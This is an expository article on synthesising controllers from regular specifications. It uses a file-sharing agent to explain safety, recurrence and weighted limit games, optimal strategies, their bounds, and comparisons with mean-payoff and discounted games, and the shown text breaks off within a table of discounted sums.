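# Synthesising agent controllers from regular specifications, and whether game values can grade safety lapses

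## What does it mean to synthesise a controller from a specification?

Reactive synthesis is the automatic construction of a controller from a formal specification. The controller is a program that interacts with its surroundings indefinitely, like an operating system or a communication protocol, and the specification defines which of the resulting infinite histories are acceptable. An engineer would normally write such a program and then check it. In synthesis, as Murano, Rubin and Zimmermann describe it in *Optimal Strategies in Weighted Limit Games* (2020), an algorithm computes the controller from the specification, and the result is correct by construction. The algorithm treats the environment as the opponent in an infinite game. Weighted versions of these games also assign weights to the moves. Whether the resulting numbers might serve as grades for how badly an agent lapses depends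 first on what the games guarantee.

### A file agent and its opponent

Suppose a software agent looks after a shared folder that holds one confidential file. When a colleague asks for the file, the agent can share it with that colleague's account, refuse, or postpone the request. At night the account system is down, and the agent can only publish a link that works for anyone who has it. The agent must not leave the file exposed, but this rule can be read in several ways.

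We model this situation as a finite graph called the arena. Each vertex belongs to either the agent or the environment, and its owner chooses the next edge. The environment is everything the agent does not control, including colleagues, outsiders and the account system. Every vertex has at least one outgoing edge, so the game can always continue. Each vertex has a label from a finite set, and the specification depends only on these labels.

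| Vertex | Who moves | Label | Possible next vertices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rest | environment | quiet | Rest (nothing happens); Request (a colleague asks for the file) |
| Request | agent | quiet | Account (open the file to the colleague's account); Wait (put the request off); Rest (refuse) |
| Account | environment | quiet | Rest (the colleague finishes and the access lapses) |
| Wait | environment | quiet | Rest (the colleague gives up); Urgent (the colleague insists, at night) |
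| Urgent | agent | quiet | Link (publish a link) |
| Link | environment | share | Cleanup (the colleague collects the file); Leak (an outsider opens the link) |
| Cleanup | agent | quiet | Revoked (withdraw the link); Link (leave it up) |
| Revoked | environment | revoke | Rest |
| Leak | environment | leak | Leak |

A play is an infinite path through the arena, and a prefix is a finite beginning of one. A strategy for the agent is a rule that picks an outgoing edge for every prefix ending at one of the agent's vertices, so its choice can depend on the whole history. A finite-state strategy is one that a finite automaton can carry out. A strategy wins from a vertex if every play that starts there and follows the strategy meets the specification.

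*Games on Graphs*, a book-length survey (Bertrand, Bouyer-Decitre and colleagues, 2023), takes the common core of most models in the field to be a game in which two players take turns, there is no chance, and both players see every move. The players' interests are strictly opposed. This doesn't require assuming that the agent's colleagues are malicious, since a strategy that holds against the worst opponent also holds against a careless one.

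The specification starts from a set K of finite label sequences. K is regular if a deterministic finite automaton (DFA) recognises it. A DFA has finitely many states and reads one label at a time, and its current state and the label together determine its next state. It accepts a sequence if it ends in a state marked as accepting. For the file agent, two states are enough: Closed, which is both the starting state and the accepting one, and Open. The label "share" takes the machine to Open, "revoke" takes it back to Closed, and the other labels leave the state unchanged. K then contains the sequences after which no link is outstanding. (A prefix has at least one vertex, so the empty sequence never matters.) After "quiet, share, quiet" the machine is in Open, and after "quiet, share, quiet, revoke, quiet" it is in Closed. Both sequences end in "quiet", so the last label alone doesn't determine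 whether a link is outstanding. The DFA's state keeps only as much of the history as is needed to determine this. A prefix whose labels form a sequence in K is a compliant prefix.

### Church's problem and its solution

The logician Alonzo Church posed the synthesis problem for circuits in 1957. In Finkbeiner's *Synthesis of Reactive Systems*, a specification is a set of infinite sequences, each recording inputs and outputs step by step. The task is to find a function that takes the inputs received so far and returns the next output, so that every infinite stream of inputs yields a sequence in the set.

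A specification can be impossible to implement even if every input stream has an acceptable output stream, because a controller must choose each output using only the inputs it has received so far. For example, a rule might require an agent to publish a link exactly when no outsider will try it on the next step. There is a right choice for every possible future, but no agent can guarantee making it, because the agent has to choose before the outsider does.

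Büchi and Landweber (1967), in *Solving Sequential Conditions by Finite State Strategies*, solved the problem for omega-regular conditions, those that a finite automaton reading infinite sequences can recognise. In their formulation, a deterministic automaton follows the play, and the set of states it visits infinitely often determines who wins. They proved that one of the two players always has a winning strategy that a finite automaton can execute. They also gave an algorithm that determines which player wins and constructs that player's automaton.

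The first of these facts, determinacy, does not hold for all games. In rock-paper-scissors, as Bertrand and colleagues point out, neither player has a winning strategy, because both move at once. Even when the players alternate moves, the axiom of choice yields infinite games in which neither has a winning strategy, though the winning conditions are far more complex than any an automaton could recognise. The second fact makes the theorem useful to an engineer, because a strategy in general is an infinite table with an entry for every history, whereas a finite automaton can be built. *History-Deterministic Parity Automata* (2025) describes this automaton as a transducer, which reads the opponent's moves and outputs the winner's, and mentions later, simpler proofs and faster algorithms. According to *Synthesis of Infinite State Systems* (2025), Church had not explicitly limited the problem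 to finite-state systems; the field narrowed it after Büchi and Landweber's result.

Determinacy also means that if the agent has no winning strategy, the environment has one. That strategy, too, can be implemented as a finite automaton. No program can then guarantee that the agent keeps the rule in that arena, and the automaton shows how the environment can force a violation.

### How synthesis differs from testing and verification

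A tester runs a finished controller in some situations, each for a limited time. If the rule is that something must never happen, one bad run refutes the controller, but good runs show only that it obeyed the rule in those runs. If the rule is that something must happen again and again, a finite test can neither prove nor refute that the controller obeys it, because a link still open when the test stopped might have closed a minute later.

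Verification also takes a finished controller, but it covers all the plays that the controller allows in the model, and it ends in a proof or a counterexample. Synthesis starts without a controller. In *Synthesis and Some of Its Challenges*, Thomas describes model checking, the automatic form of verification, as deciding whether a set is empty (here, the set of forbidden plays that the controller permits), and synthesis as finding a function that selects, from a relation between inputs and outputs, one suitable output for each input.

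In principle, one can use verification to synthesise a controller by brute force. The simpler of Büchi and Landweber's two algorithms goes through all finite automata for both players, verifying each in turn until it finds one that wins. The search ends because one player must have a winning automaton.

This depends on the candidates being finite automata. For arbitrary programs, even the verification step can fail. In Büchi and Landweber's example, the condition is that an output signal is on only finitely many times, and the program switches the signal on at time t exactly when t belongs to some computable set Q. The program meets the condition if and only if Q is finite. No algorithm can decide that for every computable Q, so no general procedure can check whether an arbitrary program meets such a condition. Synthesis avoids this difficulty because the algorithm builds only controllers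 of a kind it can prove correct.

### From finite sequences to infinite plays

K is a set of finite sequences, but a play is infinite, so we also need to define when a play satisfies K. *A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties* (Manna and Pnueli, 1990) gives four definitions, which differ in how many of the play's prefixes must lie in K. When K is the set of sequences that leave no link outstanding, as above, each definition gives the file agent a different rule.

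| Prefixes that must be compliant | Class | Rule for the file agent |
|---|---|---|
| every one | safety | Never publish a link. |
| at least one | guarantee | If you inherit a folder with a link open, close it at some point; after that anything goes. |
| infinitely many | recurrence | Publish links if you must, but always return to having none open. |
| all but finitely many | persistence | Links are allowed for a while; from some point on there must never be one open. |

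These are four different demands on an agent, and "do not leave confidential files exposed" could reasonably mean at least three of them. Recurrence is the class that allows lapses to keep happening for ever, provided that each one ends. It doesn't limit how long a lapse may last or how serious it may be. Weighted limit games address this omission.

Manna and Pnueli also show that the classes come in dual pairs. Whatever violates a safety property satisfies a guarantee property, and the same holds between recurrence and persistence. In a game, the environment wins exactly when the agent's condition fails, so its winning condition is the dual of the agent's. It can defeat a safety property by forcing a single non-compliant prefix, but to defeat a recurrence property it must bring the play to a point after which no prefix is compliant.

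*LTLf+ and PPLTL+* (Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2024) writes the four conditions as quantifiers over prefixes and builds two specification languages from them. Combining the four with "and", "or" and "not" is enough to express everything in linear temporal logic (LTL), probably the most common specification language in the field. No single condition is enough on its own. Murano and colleagues give the example of the set of sequences over two letters, a and b, in which a occurs only finitely often. This set is a persistence property, and no choice of K can express it as a recurrence property.

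### Solving a safety game by hand

On the simplest reading, the agent's duty is to ensure that no outsider ever obtains the file. K is now the set of label sequences without "leak", every prefix must belong to K, and the agent wins if the play never reaches the vertex Leak.

The method Bertrand and colleagues give for such games works backwards from the bad vertices. It starts with the set {Leak}. It then adds every environment vertex with at least one edge into the set, because the environment can take that edge, and every agent vertex whose edges all lead into the set, because the agent cannot avoid it. It repeats this step until the set stops growing.

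The first round adds Link, because an outsider may open the link. The second adds Urgent, because the agent's only move there is to publish a link. Cleanup stays out, because the agent can withdraw the link there. The third round adds Wait, because the colleague may insist. The fourth adds nothing, because Request has an edge to Wait but also has edges to Account and Rest, which are both still outside.

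The agent must therefore avoid the losing set, which consists of Leak, Link, Urgent and Wait. The environment can force a leak within k moves from any vertex added to this set in round k. Among the five remaining vertices, no environment edge leads into the losing set, and every agent vertex has at least one edge that stays out of it. The controller consists of those agent edges. At Request it opens the file to the colleague's account or refuses, and at Cleanup it withdraws the link. It needs no memory because its choice of move depends only on the current vertex.

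Wait puts a request off, which exposes nothing and has the harmless label "quiet", so a filter that blocked only the publishing of links would allow it. But if a colleague then insists, the agent has no acceptable move. The backward computation detects such traps no matter how many moves ahead they are.

When compliance depends on the history, as it does with outstanding links, we run the DFA alongside the play. Each vertex of the resulting graph pairs an arena vertex with a DFA state, and a pair is bad if its DFA state is not accepting. The procedure is the same on this larger graph, and the controller's memory is the DFA state.

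The solution also shows a weakness of safety rules. A controller that refuses every request wins the game, and nothing in the algorithm favours a more helpful one. Manna and Pnueli warn of this problem, which they call underspecification. Their example is a rule that two processes must never be in a critical section of code at once, which a system satisfies if no process ever enters. Requiring that requests succeed helps, but the result can still be surprising. Finkbeiner discusses an arbiter, a circuit that shares a resource between two clients. It must eventually answer every request and never serve both clients at once. A circuit that ignores the requests and alternates between the clients meets both requirements.

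### What "provably compliant" means

Calling the file agent's controller provably compliant means one can prove that every play in this arena that starts at Rest and follows the controller satisfies the condition. The proof covers infinitely many plays, including those in which colleagues and outsiders make the worst possible move at every turn, and it does not depend on how likely any play is. But it covers only plays that follow the arena's edges.

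In the table above, a colleague who has access through an account can only finish and leave. If we add an edge from Account to Leak, to represent a colleague who forwards the file to a friend outside the company, Account enters the losing set in the first round and refusing becomes the only safe move at Request. The controller that opened the file to accounts is still provably safe in the original arena, but it allows a leak in the new one.

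The labels matter in the same way. If the file system reports "revoke" while the link is still live, the DFA moves to Closed, and the prefix is compliant in the model even though anyone with the link can read the file.

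## What can be guaranteed to an agent that must return to compliance again and again?

Weighted limit games keep the recurrence property and assign a weight to every move. The agent must still return to compliance infinitely often, but it now also tries to minimise the weight of the heaviest stretch between successive returns.

### The arena and its weights

The game has a set K of finite label sequences and an arena with weighted edges. Murano and colleagues allow any non-negative whole number as a weight, which can stand for time, money or harm. The agent wins a play if infinitely many prefixes of the play's label sequence are in K. The set of infinite sequences that meet this condition is called the limit of K, written lim(K), and is the same as the recurrence property of K. The game is regular if a DFA recognises K. As Murano and colleagues recall, Landweber showed in 1969 that the limits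 of regular sets are exactly the conditions that deterministic Büchi automata recognise. Such an automaton is a DFA that reads infinite sequences and accepts those whose runs visit accepting states infinitely often.

Suppose the file agent now manages access rights. From time to time someone opens the file to outsiders, and the agent has to respond.

| Vertex | Who moves | Possible next vertices, with weights |
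|---|---|---|
| C, compliant | environment | C (nothing happens, 0); X (someone opens access, 0) |
| X, exposed | agent | C (revoke access, 5); H (ask an operator, 1); X (leave it open, 2) |
| H, handed over | environment | C (the operator closes access at once, 1); D (the operator is busy, 3) |
| D, delayed | environment | C (the operator closes access late, 4) |

Revoking is undesirable because it interrupts everyone who is using the file. Vertex C is labelled "closed" and the other three are labelled "open". K contains the sequences that end in "closed", so a prefix is compliant exactly when it ends at C. A two-state DFA recognises K, and the current vertex already determines the DFA's state, so we can work directly on the four vertices.

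### The value of a play

For positions j and j′ of a play, let w(j, j′) be the sum of the weights on the edges from j to j′. The value of the play is

sup over all j of min { w(j, j′) : j′ > j and the prefix ending at j′ is compliant },

where the minimum of an empty set is ∞. From each position we look ahead to the next compliant prefix and add up the weights on the way. The supremum is the largest of these sums, or their least upper bound if no sum is the largest.

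We can ignore positions in the middle of a gap because weights are never negative, so the sum from such a position is at most the sum from the start of the gap. The value of a play is therefore its largest gap weight, counting the stretch before the first compliant prefix as a gap. A strategy's value from a vertex is the supremum of the values of all plays that start there and follow the strategy.

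In the access game, an agent that always revokes has value 5 from C, because the environment can open access with weight 0 and the agent then closes it with weight 5. An agent that always asks the operator has value 8, because the environment can choose the busy operator, and the weights are then 1, 3 and 4. With a prompt operator the total would be only 2, but the value reflects the worst play, however rare. An agent that leaves access open once and then revokes has value 7, and one that leaves it open for ever has infinite value.

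The definition counts weights between any two successive compliant prefixes, even adjacent ones. If the edge on which nothing happens had weight 6, no controller could have a value below 6 from C, although the environment could force that gap without any exposure. A designer who wants the value to measure lapses should therefore give weight zero to edges that lead from one compliant moment to the next.

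The value also depends on K itself, and Murano and colleagues point out that two sets with the same limit can give different values. Suppose we count a prefix as compliant only if it ends at C and has visited C an even number of times. A play visits C infinitely often exactly when it has infinitely many such prefixes, so the agent wins the same plays as before. But a gap can now contain two exposures, and the best value from C rises from 5 to 10.

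### Finite value and winning

Every play with a finite value is a winning play. If a play had only finitely many compliant prefixes, none would follow a position after the last of them. The minimum at that position would be taken over an empty set, so the play's value would be ∞. Likewise, if a strategy has a finite value from a vertex, the agent wins every play that starts there and follows the strategy.

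The converse fails, because a winning strategy can have infinite value. Suppose that at the n-th exposure the agent leaves access open n times and then revokes it. Access always closes in the end, so the agent wins. But if the environment keeps opening access, the gap weights are 7, 9, 11 and so on. They grow without bound, so the play has infinite value, and so does the strategy.

To behave like this, the agent has to count its exposures without limit, which no finite automaton can do. On a finite arena, a winning finite-state strategy also has a finite value, because no gap can have more steps than there are combinations of vertex, DFA state and memory state. In a longer gap, some combination would occur twice. The agent would react the same way both times, so the environment could repeat the moves in between forever. The play would then never become compliant again, and the strategy would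 not be winning.

Büchi and Landweber's theorem guarantees a finite-state winning strategy whenever the agent can win. Murano and colleagues conclude that on a finite arena the agent can win from a vertex exactly when it can win from there with a finite value. An agent that can satisfy the recurrence property on such an arena can therefore also keep its lapses bounded, and the remaining problem is to find the smallest bound.

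### The theorems

Let |V| and |E| be the numbers of vertices and edges in the arena, |Q| and |F| the numbers of states and accepting states of the DFA, and W the largest weight. For every regular weighted limit game on a finite arena, Murano and colleagues prove the following:

- The agent has an optimal strategy that a finite automaton can carry out.
- An algorithm computes one in time O(|V|³ · |E| · |Q|² · |F|²), counting each arithmetic operation as one step.
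- The strategy needs at most |V| · |Q| · |F| memory states.
- From each vertex its value is either infinite or at most (|V| · |Q| + 1) · W.

An optimal strategy must do at least as well from every vertex as every other strategy, including those with infinite memory. The environment also has an optimal strategy, and both strategies guarantee the same value. In the access game, the environment's optimal strategy opens access whenever the play is at C and chooses the busy operator whenever it is at H. Against this strategy, no agent can achieve a value below 5 from C, so the agent that always revokes is optimal.

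The last item gives a bound that can be computed without solving the game. For the access game, the bound is (4 · 2 + 1) · 5 = 45, which is nine times the true value.

### Forcing one return as cheaply as possible

The algorithm has one computation nested inside another. The inner one finds the minimum cost for the agent to force the play to a compliant prefix once, without considering the infinite future. In general it works on pairs of an arena vertex and a DFA state, but in the access game the vertices are enough.

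Every vertex receives a rank, which starts at ∞. In each round the algorithm recomputes all ranks from those of the previous round:

- A compliant vertex gets rank 0.
- At any other agent vertex, the algorithm adds the weight of each outgoing edge to the rank of the vertex it leads to, and takes the smallest sum.
- At any other environment vertex it takes the largest sum.

A rank never goes up, because the algorithm keeps the old one if it is smaller. The computation stops when a round changes nothing.

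| Round | C | D | H | X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |
| 1 | 0 | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | ∞ | 5 |
| 3 | 0 | 4 | 7 | 5 |

The only move from D is back to C, with weight 4. At H, the environment compares 1 + 0 with 3 + 4 and chooses the busy operator, so H has rank 7. At X, the agent compares 5 for revoking, 1 + 7 = 8 for asking, and 2 + 5 = 7 for leaving access open and then acting. The smallest is 5, and a fourth round doesn't change any ranks.

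The final ranks are correct because each player can enforce them. Suppose the agent always takes an edge whose weight plus the next vertex's rank equals the current rank. No edge of the environment gives a larger sum than the current rank, so every move lowers the rank by at least the weight of the edge taken, and the total weight on the way to a compliant vertex cannot exceed the starting rank. If the environment always takes an edge with the largest sum, the accumulated weight plus the current rank never falls below the starting rank, so the agent cannot reach a compliant vertex with a smaller total.

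Edges of weight zero need more care, because an agent could cycle through them for ever without increasing the total weight. Murano and colleagues rule this out using the settling time of each vertex, which is the round in which it receives its final rank. The agent chooses an edge to a vertex that settled exactly one round earlier. With every move, either the rank falls, or the rank stays the same and the settling time falls. Neither can fall for ever, so the play must reach a compliant vertex.

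This procedure resembles the backward computation for safety games, which also adds vertices in rounds. The older method, applied to a set of goal vertices, finds the route with the fewest moves, whereas the ranks give the route with the lowest total weight. In one of the paper's examples, a vertex has an edge of weight 99 directly to the goal and a longer path of total weight 11. A controller that minimised moves would take the direct edge.

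### Returning for ever

A low-weight return can lead to a compliant vertex from which the next return has a high weight. Suppose we add a fifth vertex P, for "parked". At X the agent can now also move the file to a temporary folder, at weight 2. P counts as compliant, but its only edge leads back to C and has weight 9, because restoring the file exposes it during the transfer. An agent that always took the single return with the lowest weight would park the file every time, and its value would be 9.

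The outer computation corrects this. It also assigns ranks, but they start at 0 and can only rise. In each round, the algorithm uses each rank currently held by a compliant vertex as a threshold t and runs the inner computation with a smaller goal, the compliant vertices of rank at most t. If a play starts inside the goal, the algorithm requires at least one move before the next visit, since otherwise the return would have zero cost. For each vertex and each t, it then takes the largest of three numbers: the vertex's old rank, the cost of forcing a visit to the goal, and t. The vertex's new rank is the smallest of these results over all thresholds.

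| Round | C | P | X | H | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 9 | 2 | 7 | 4 |
| 2 | 5 | 9 | 5 | 7 | 4 |
| 3 | 5 | 9 | 5 | 7 | 5 |

In the first round the algorithm treats all compliant vertices as equally good, and parking gives X the rank 2. But P now has rank 9, so in the second round the algorithm can either accept 9 as the threshold or aim for C alone. Aiming for C is better because it gives X the rank 5. In the third round the rank of D rises from 4 to 5, because the return from D takes only 4 but the environment can then open access again and force a gap of 5. A fourth round changes nothing.

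Without P, the calculation ends with the same values for the four original vertices: 5 for C, X and D, and 7 for H. The final values differ from the inner ranks at C and D because the inner rank is the worst cost of the next return, while the final value is the worst gap in the entire future.

The agent's strategy follows from the table. At the start, the agent selects the threshold that gave the current vertex its rank and takes the lowest-weight route to a compliant vertex whose rank is at or below that threshold. There it selects a threshold in the same way and continues. Each threshold is at most the rank of the vertex where the agent selected it, so the ranks of successive goals never rise, and no gap weighs more than the rank of the starting vertex.

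The environment can force a gap at least that heavy. Between one compliant vertex and the next, its strategy ensures that either the gap weighs at least as much as the rank at the first vertex, or the next compliant vertex has a higher rank, or that next vertex has the same rank and an earlier settling time, now counted in outer rounds. The last two outcomes cannot continue forever, because there are finitely many ranks and settling times cannot fall below zero. The environment therefore eventually forces such a gap, unless the play stops being compliant altogether, in which case the play has infinite value.

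The inner and outer computations start from opposite ends. A return has to happen after finitely many moves, so the inner computation gives a vertex a finite rank only once it has found a way to force a return from there. Returning for ever has no last step at which to check success, so the outer computation starts with the most favourable ranks and raises them whenever the environment can do more damage. If all weights are zero, every rank is either 0 or ∞, and the method reduces to the classical nested algorithm for deciding who wins a Büchi game.

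### Where the bounds come from

The running time is at most the product of the bounds on the nested loops. Murano and colleagues show that the outer ranks settle within |V| · |F| + 1 rounds. Each round needs at most |V| · |F| inner computations, one for each threshold. An inner computation takes at most |V| · |Q| + 1 rounds, each going through at most |E| · |Q| edges.

The memory bound holds because the controller stores only the DFA state and its target threshold. It doesn't keep a running total of the weight, which would require a counter.

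An example from the paper shows why the threshold can be necessary. In a small version, the agent makes every move and starts at one of three entrances, numbered 1 to 3. Moving from entrance j to a shared corridor has cost 2j. Leaving the corridor by exit i has cost 4 − i, and the agent then stays at that exit for ever, compliant, at a cost of 4 + i per step. The value is the larger of 2j + 4 − i and 4 + i. From entrance 2, exits 1, 2 and 3 give values of 7, 6 and 7. In general, the best exit has the same number as the entrance. The agent reaches the same corridor from every entrance, so an optimal agent has to remember which one it used.

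The agent must also count its steps in the corridor, because the specification fixes their number. With n entrances and a count that needs s − 1 states, an optimal controller needs at least n · (s − 1) memory states. This lower bound doesn't grow with the number of accepting states. Murano and colleagues expect that the factor |F| in the upper bound is unnecessary, but leave the question open. Much of the memory is needed because the controller must be optimal from every vertex. An agent that always begins at the same entrance needs only the s − 1 states for counting.

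An optimal play never repeats a pair of vertex and DFA state on its way to the next goal, so after the first edge out of the previous goal it takes at most |V| · |Q| edges. Each edge has weight at most W, so the value is at most (|V| · |Q| + 1) · W. Murano and colleagues give an example with seven vertices in a ring, labelled a, b, a, b, a, b and c. Each a-vertex has a loop, and every edge has weight W except the one that closes the ring, which has weight 0. The DFA requires exactly five a's before each b, and only c brings the agent back to compliance. The agent must go round each loop four times and then take two edges to reach the next pair or c, which makes six edges for each of the three pairs. The only winning play therefore has value 18 · W. A complete DFA for this rule has eight states, including one for sequences that can no longer be made compliant, so the general bound is 57 ·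 W. In larger versions of the example, the bound approaches twice the true value. It is therefore tight up to a constant factor, and any general bound must include the product of arena size and DFA size.

Whoever writes a specification can make long lapses unavoidable, because the rule itself may require a long path back to compliance, even if the arena is small and no edge has a large weight.

### Bounded lapses are still lapses

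The controller that always revokes guarantees that whenever someone opens access, the gap weighs at most 5, whatever the environment does. It does not limit how often this happens, because the environment can open access every time the play returns to C. In that case, half of all positions are exposed, and after k exposures the total weight is 5k.

Under the safety property "access is never open", the agent loses this same game at once, because the environment can move from C to X and the agent cannot prevent it. Under the recurrence property, the same sequence of events is a win with value 5. The recurrence property suits a rule such as "close any unauthorised access promptly", where lapses are unavoidable and the response is what matters. It does not suit a rule whose first violation does irreparable damage. For example, if an outsider copies a file while access is open, closing the access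 a moment later makes the prefix compliant again but does not undo the copying.

The bound also applies to weight, which need not represent time. If an exposed vertex had a loop of weight zero, an agent could repeat the loop many times without increasing the value. It could not repeat it forever, because the play would then have no further compliant prefix and its value would be infinite.

### Adding a hard rule

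Many agents need both rules that forbid some events outright and rules that allow others if the agent repairs them with little effort. To combine the two, we first compute the losing set of the safety game, remove it from the arena, and then solve the weighted limit game on what is left.

Suppose a hard rule forbids D because the law does not allow an exposure to wait for a busy operator. The environment can move from H to D, so H must be removed too. X stays because the agent has other edges there, and C stays because neither of its edges leads to H or D. On the remaining arena, the agent can revoke access or leave it open. The optimal value from C is still 5, because the optimal controller never asked the operator. If revoking had weight 10, the optimal value would be 8 without the rule, achieved by asking the operator, and 10 with it.

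The restriction is sound because, as in any solved safety game, no environment move leaves the remaining arena and the agent always has a move that stays in it. The restriction also keeps every strategy that obeys the hard rule against every environment, since such a strategy never enters the removed part, where the environment could force a violation. The optimum on the restricted arena is therefore the optimum among all strategies that obey the rule.

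Weinert (2020), in *Quantitative Reductions and Vertex-Ranked Infinite Games*, proves a closely related lemma. In these games each vertex has a fixed rank. A play's score is the highest rank it visits if the play also meets some other winning condition, and infinite otherwise. To decide whether the agent can keep the score at or below b, we remove every vertex from which the environment can force a visit to a rank above b. The agent succeeds exactly when the starting vertex remains and the agent can meet the other condition from there in the remaining arena. If we give forbidden vertices rank 1, all others rank 0, and set b to 0, this is the hard rule combined with a recurrence property. The lemma does not cover gap weights, but the argument above also applies to them because it depends on which strategies remain available, not on how we score them.

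If the hard rule depends on the history, a second DFA has to run alongside the play, which enlarges the graph. According to *Satisfiability-Based Methods for Reactive Synthesis from Safety Specifications* (2016), deciding whether a safe controller exists takes linear time on a graph written out in full.

Other synthesis methods also handle safety first. In the GR(1) approach, as Zhu, De Giacomo and Di Stasio describe it, safety conditions determine which moves are possible, and the other goals must be met using those moves. *Symbolic Solution of Emerson-Lei Games for Reactive Synthesis* (2023) likewise builds the arena from the safety part of a formula and then solves a game for the rest.

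Sohail and Somenzi (2012), in *Safety first*, prove that one can handle safety and persistence properties before all others without missing any solution. They also show that this does not hold for recurrence properties. In their example, the agent moves from a to either b or c, and both lead back to a. It must visit both b and c infinitely often. An algorithm that solves the first goal by itself returns the move from a to b and discards the move to c, so the agent can no longer meet the second goal. Yet the agent could meet both goals by alternating, which takes one bit of memory. A safety game is different because its solution keeps every move that stays in the safe region, so later stages can choose among all of them.

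A designer might prefer to skip the safety stage and put a huge weight M on every edge into a forbidden vertex. This works if M is greater than (|V| · |Q| + 1) · W, where W is the largest ordinary weight. If any controller both obeys the hard rule and has a finite value, the best such controller has a value below M, and the optimal strategy never lets the play take a forbidden edge. If no such controller exists, removing the forbidden vertices shows that the demands are incompatible, but the penalty method may still return a controller that allows the forbidden event. Such a controller has a value of at least M, so anyone who uses penalties has to check whether the value is below M.

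Even after a successful safety stage, the agent may be unable to keep returning to compliance. If D is forbidden and the agent also has no right to revoke access, it can only leave access open at X. It never breaks the hard rule, but its value is infinite.

### Credit for good behaviour

The theorems require weights of zero or more. Murano and colleagues give a small game in which the result fails if weights can be negative, as they would need to be for an agent to offset the penalty for a lapse with credit for useful work.

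The agent makes every move and goes round three vertices, v₀, v₁ and v₂. A prefix is compliant when the agent has completed a round. At v₁ it may stay as long as it likes before it moves on, and staying lowers the weight of the round. If it visits v₁ j times in every round, each gap has weight −j. (Here we have to measure from one compliant prefix to the next. With negative weights, the minimum in the original formula could pick a later compliant prefix instead of the nearest one.)

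For every j, one finite-state strategy achieves −j and another achieves −(j + 1), which is better. To win, a finite automaton must leave v₁ after some fixed number of steps, so no finite-state strategy is the best. Infinite memory doesn't help either. The first round of any winning play ends after finitely many steps with some weight −j, and the play's value cannot be lower than that. A strategy that stays one step longer in every round beats it. The agent can always improve its score by postponing its return, so no controller is optimal.

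### Arenas without end

The theorems also require a finite arena. In an infinite arena, the agent may be able to win without being able to bound its lapses. Murano and colleagues show this with an arena in which the agent has no choices.

The environment makes every move, and every edge has weight 1. From a bottom vertex labelled a, the environment climbs through vertices labelled b for any number of steps. If it turns round after n steps, it must descend through exactly n vertices labelled c before it reaches the bottom again. A prefix is compliant unless it ends on the way down. We could read b as opening another access right during a permitted procedure, and c as closing one after the procedure has ended.

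The agent wins every play, because every prefix is compliant if the environment climbs for ever, and the play must return to the bottom if the environment turns round. But a descent from height n produces a gap of weight n + 1. The environment can climb one step, then two, then three, returning to the bottom each time, so the gaps grow without limit. The agent's only strategy is to watch, and the value of that strategy is infinite.

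The argument for finite arenas fails here because a long gap no longer has to repeat a combination of vertex and memory state. Vertices therefore fall into three classes instead of two: the agent can win with a bounded value, can win only without a bound, or cannot win. A single unbounded counter is enough to cause this. If an engineer caps the counter at N to make the model finite, the theorems apply again and the value is N + 1, but this bound holds in the real system only if the cap does.

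Murano and colleagues conjecture that their nested computation, with some adaptations, still characterises the best values in infinite arenas. It might then need infinitely many rounds, so it would no longer be an algorithm.

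## What do other weighted games guarantee?

A weighted limit game scores a play by its heaviest gap, so a lapse that happens once and one that recurs forever have the same value. Older payoffs instead add up the weights of the whole play and allow negative weights. But on their own they do not refer to any specification, so an agent can score well without ever complying with one.

The access game shows the differences. At X, revoking access has weight 5, leaving it open has weight 2 per step, and asking a busy operator leads to weights of 1, 3 and 4.

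### The long-run average

The mean payoff of a play with weights w₀, w₁, w₂, … is its long-run average weight per step:

lim sup (n → ∞) of (w₀ + w₁ + … + wₙ₋₁) / n

The formula uses a limit superior because the running averages may not converge. Bertrand and colleagues show that using the limit inferior instead leaves the value of each vertex unchanged. The agent tries to minimise the average if the weights are costs and maximise it if they are rewards.

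Suppose the environment opens access whenever it can and the operator is always busy. An agent that always revokes repeats a two-step cycle of weight 5, so its mean weight is 2.5 per step. An agent that always asks repeats a four-step cycle of weight 8, so its mean is 2. An agent that leaves access open forever also has a mean of 2. No cycle has a lower mean against this environment, so the last two controllers are both optimal, even though the one that leaves access open has infinite value in the weighted limit game because it never closes access.

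An optimal strategy in a mean-payoff game guarantees a bound on the long-run average but nothing about any particular stretch of play. A finite number of initial steps has no effect on the mean payoff, so an agent could leave access open for a million steps before starting to play optimally and still get the same payoff.

### Why memory does not help

A positional strategy chooses each move based only on the current vertex. Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski proved in 1979 that such strategies suffice in mean-payoff games on finite arenas, a property known as positional determinacy. In Dorfman and Zwick's formulation (*Strategy recovery for Mean-Payoff Games is as hard as solving them*, 2026), every vertex has a value, and each player has a single positional strategy that secures the value of any starting vertex, even against an opponent with unlimited memory.

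When both players use positional strategies, they make the same choices each time the play returns to a vertex. The play therefore follows a path into a cycle and then repeats that cycle forever. The path does not affect the long-run average, so the outcome is the mean weight of the cycle.

The proof in Bertrand and colleagues explains why a player with memory cannot do better. It compares the game with a short one, which ends when the play first closes a cycle and has the mean of that cycle as its payoff. The short game lasts at most |V| moves, so working backwards from its possible endings yields an optimal strategy for each player and a value x. The agent can also use its strategy in the infinite game if it deletes each cycle from its record of the play as soon as the cycle closes, then continues as if the cycle had not happened. Every deleted cycle has a mean of at most x, and what remains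 in the record is a path without repeated vertices, which is too short to affect the long-run average. This keeps the average at or below x, and the environment can use the same method to keep it at or above x.

The record is still a form of memory, but a further step removes it. If an agent vertex v has several outgoing edges, restarting the short game at the first visit to v leaves all values unchanged. After a restart the route to v no longer matters, so the agent can take the same edge from v every time. We delete the other edges out of v and repeat the argument for the next vertex, until every agent vertex has only one outgoing edge.

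A positional optimal strategy also bounds the total weight after any finite number of steps. If the weights lie between 0 and W and the starting vertex has value x, the total after n steps is at most n · x + (|V| − 1) · W. This holds because removing the cycles from the path leaves at most |V| − 1 edges, and each cycle has a mean weight of at most x. In the access game, an agent that always asks the operator collects at most 2n + 15.

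### Counting early costs more

The discounted sum of a play is

(1 − λ) · (w₀ + λw₁ + λ²w₂ + …)

where the discount factor λ lies strictly between 0 and 1. The factor 1 − λ in front ensures that a constant weight of 1 has payoff 1. An optimal strategy guarantees a bound on this sum, in which early costs count more than late ones. With λ = 0.9, a weight at step 50 counts about half a per cent as much as the same weight at the start.

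The choice of λ can change the optimal move. These are the worst discounted sums in the access game for plays that start at X:

| λ | Always revoke | Always ask | Leave open for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.33 | 1.87 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.63 | 2.02 | 2 |

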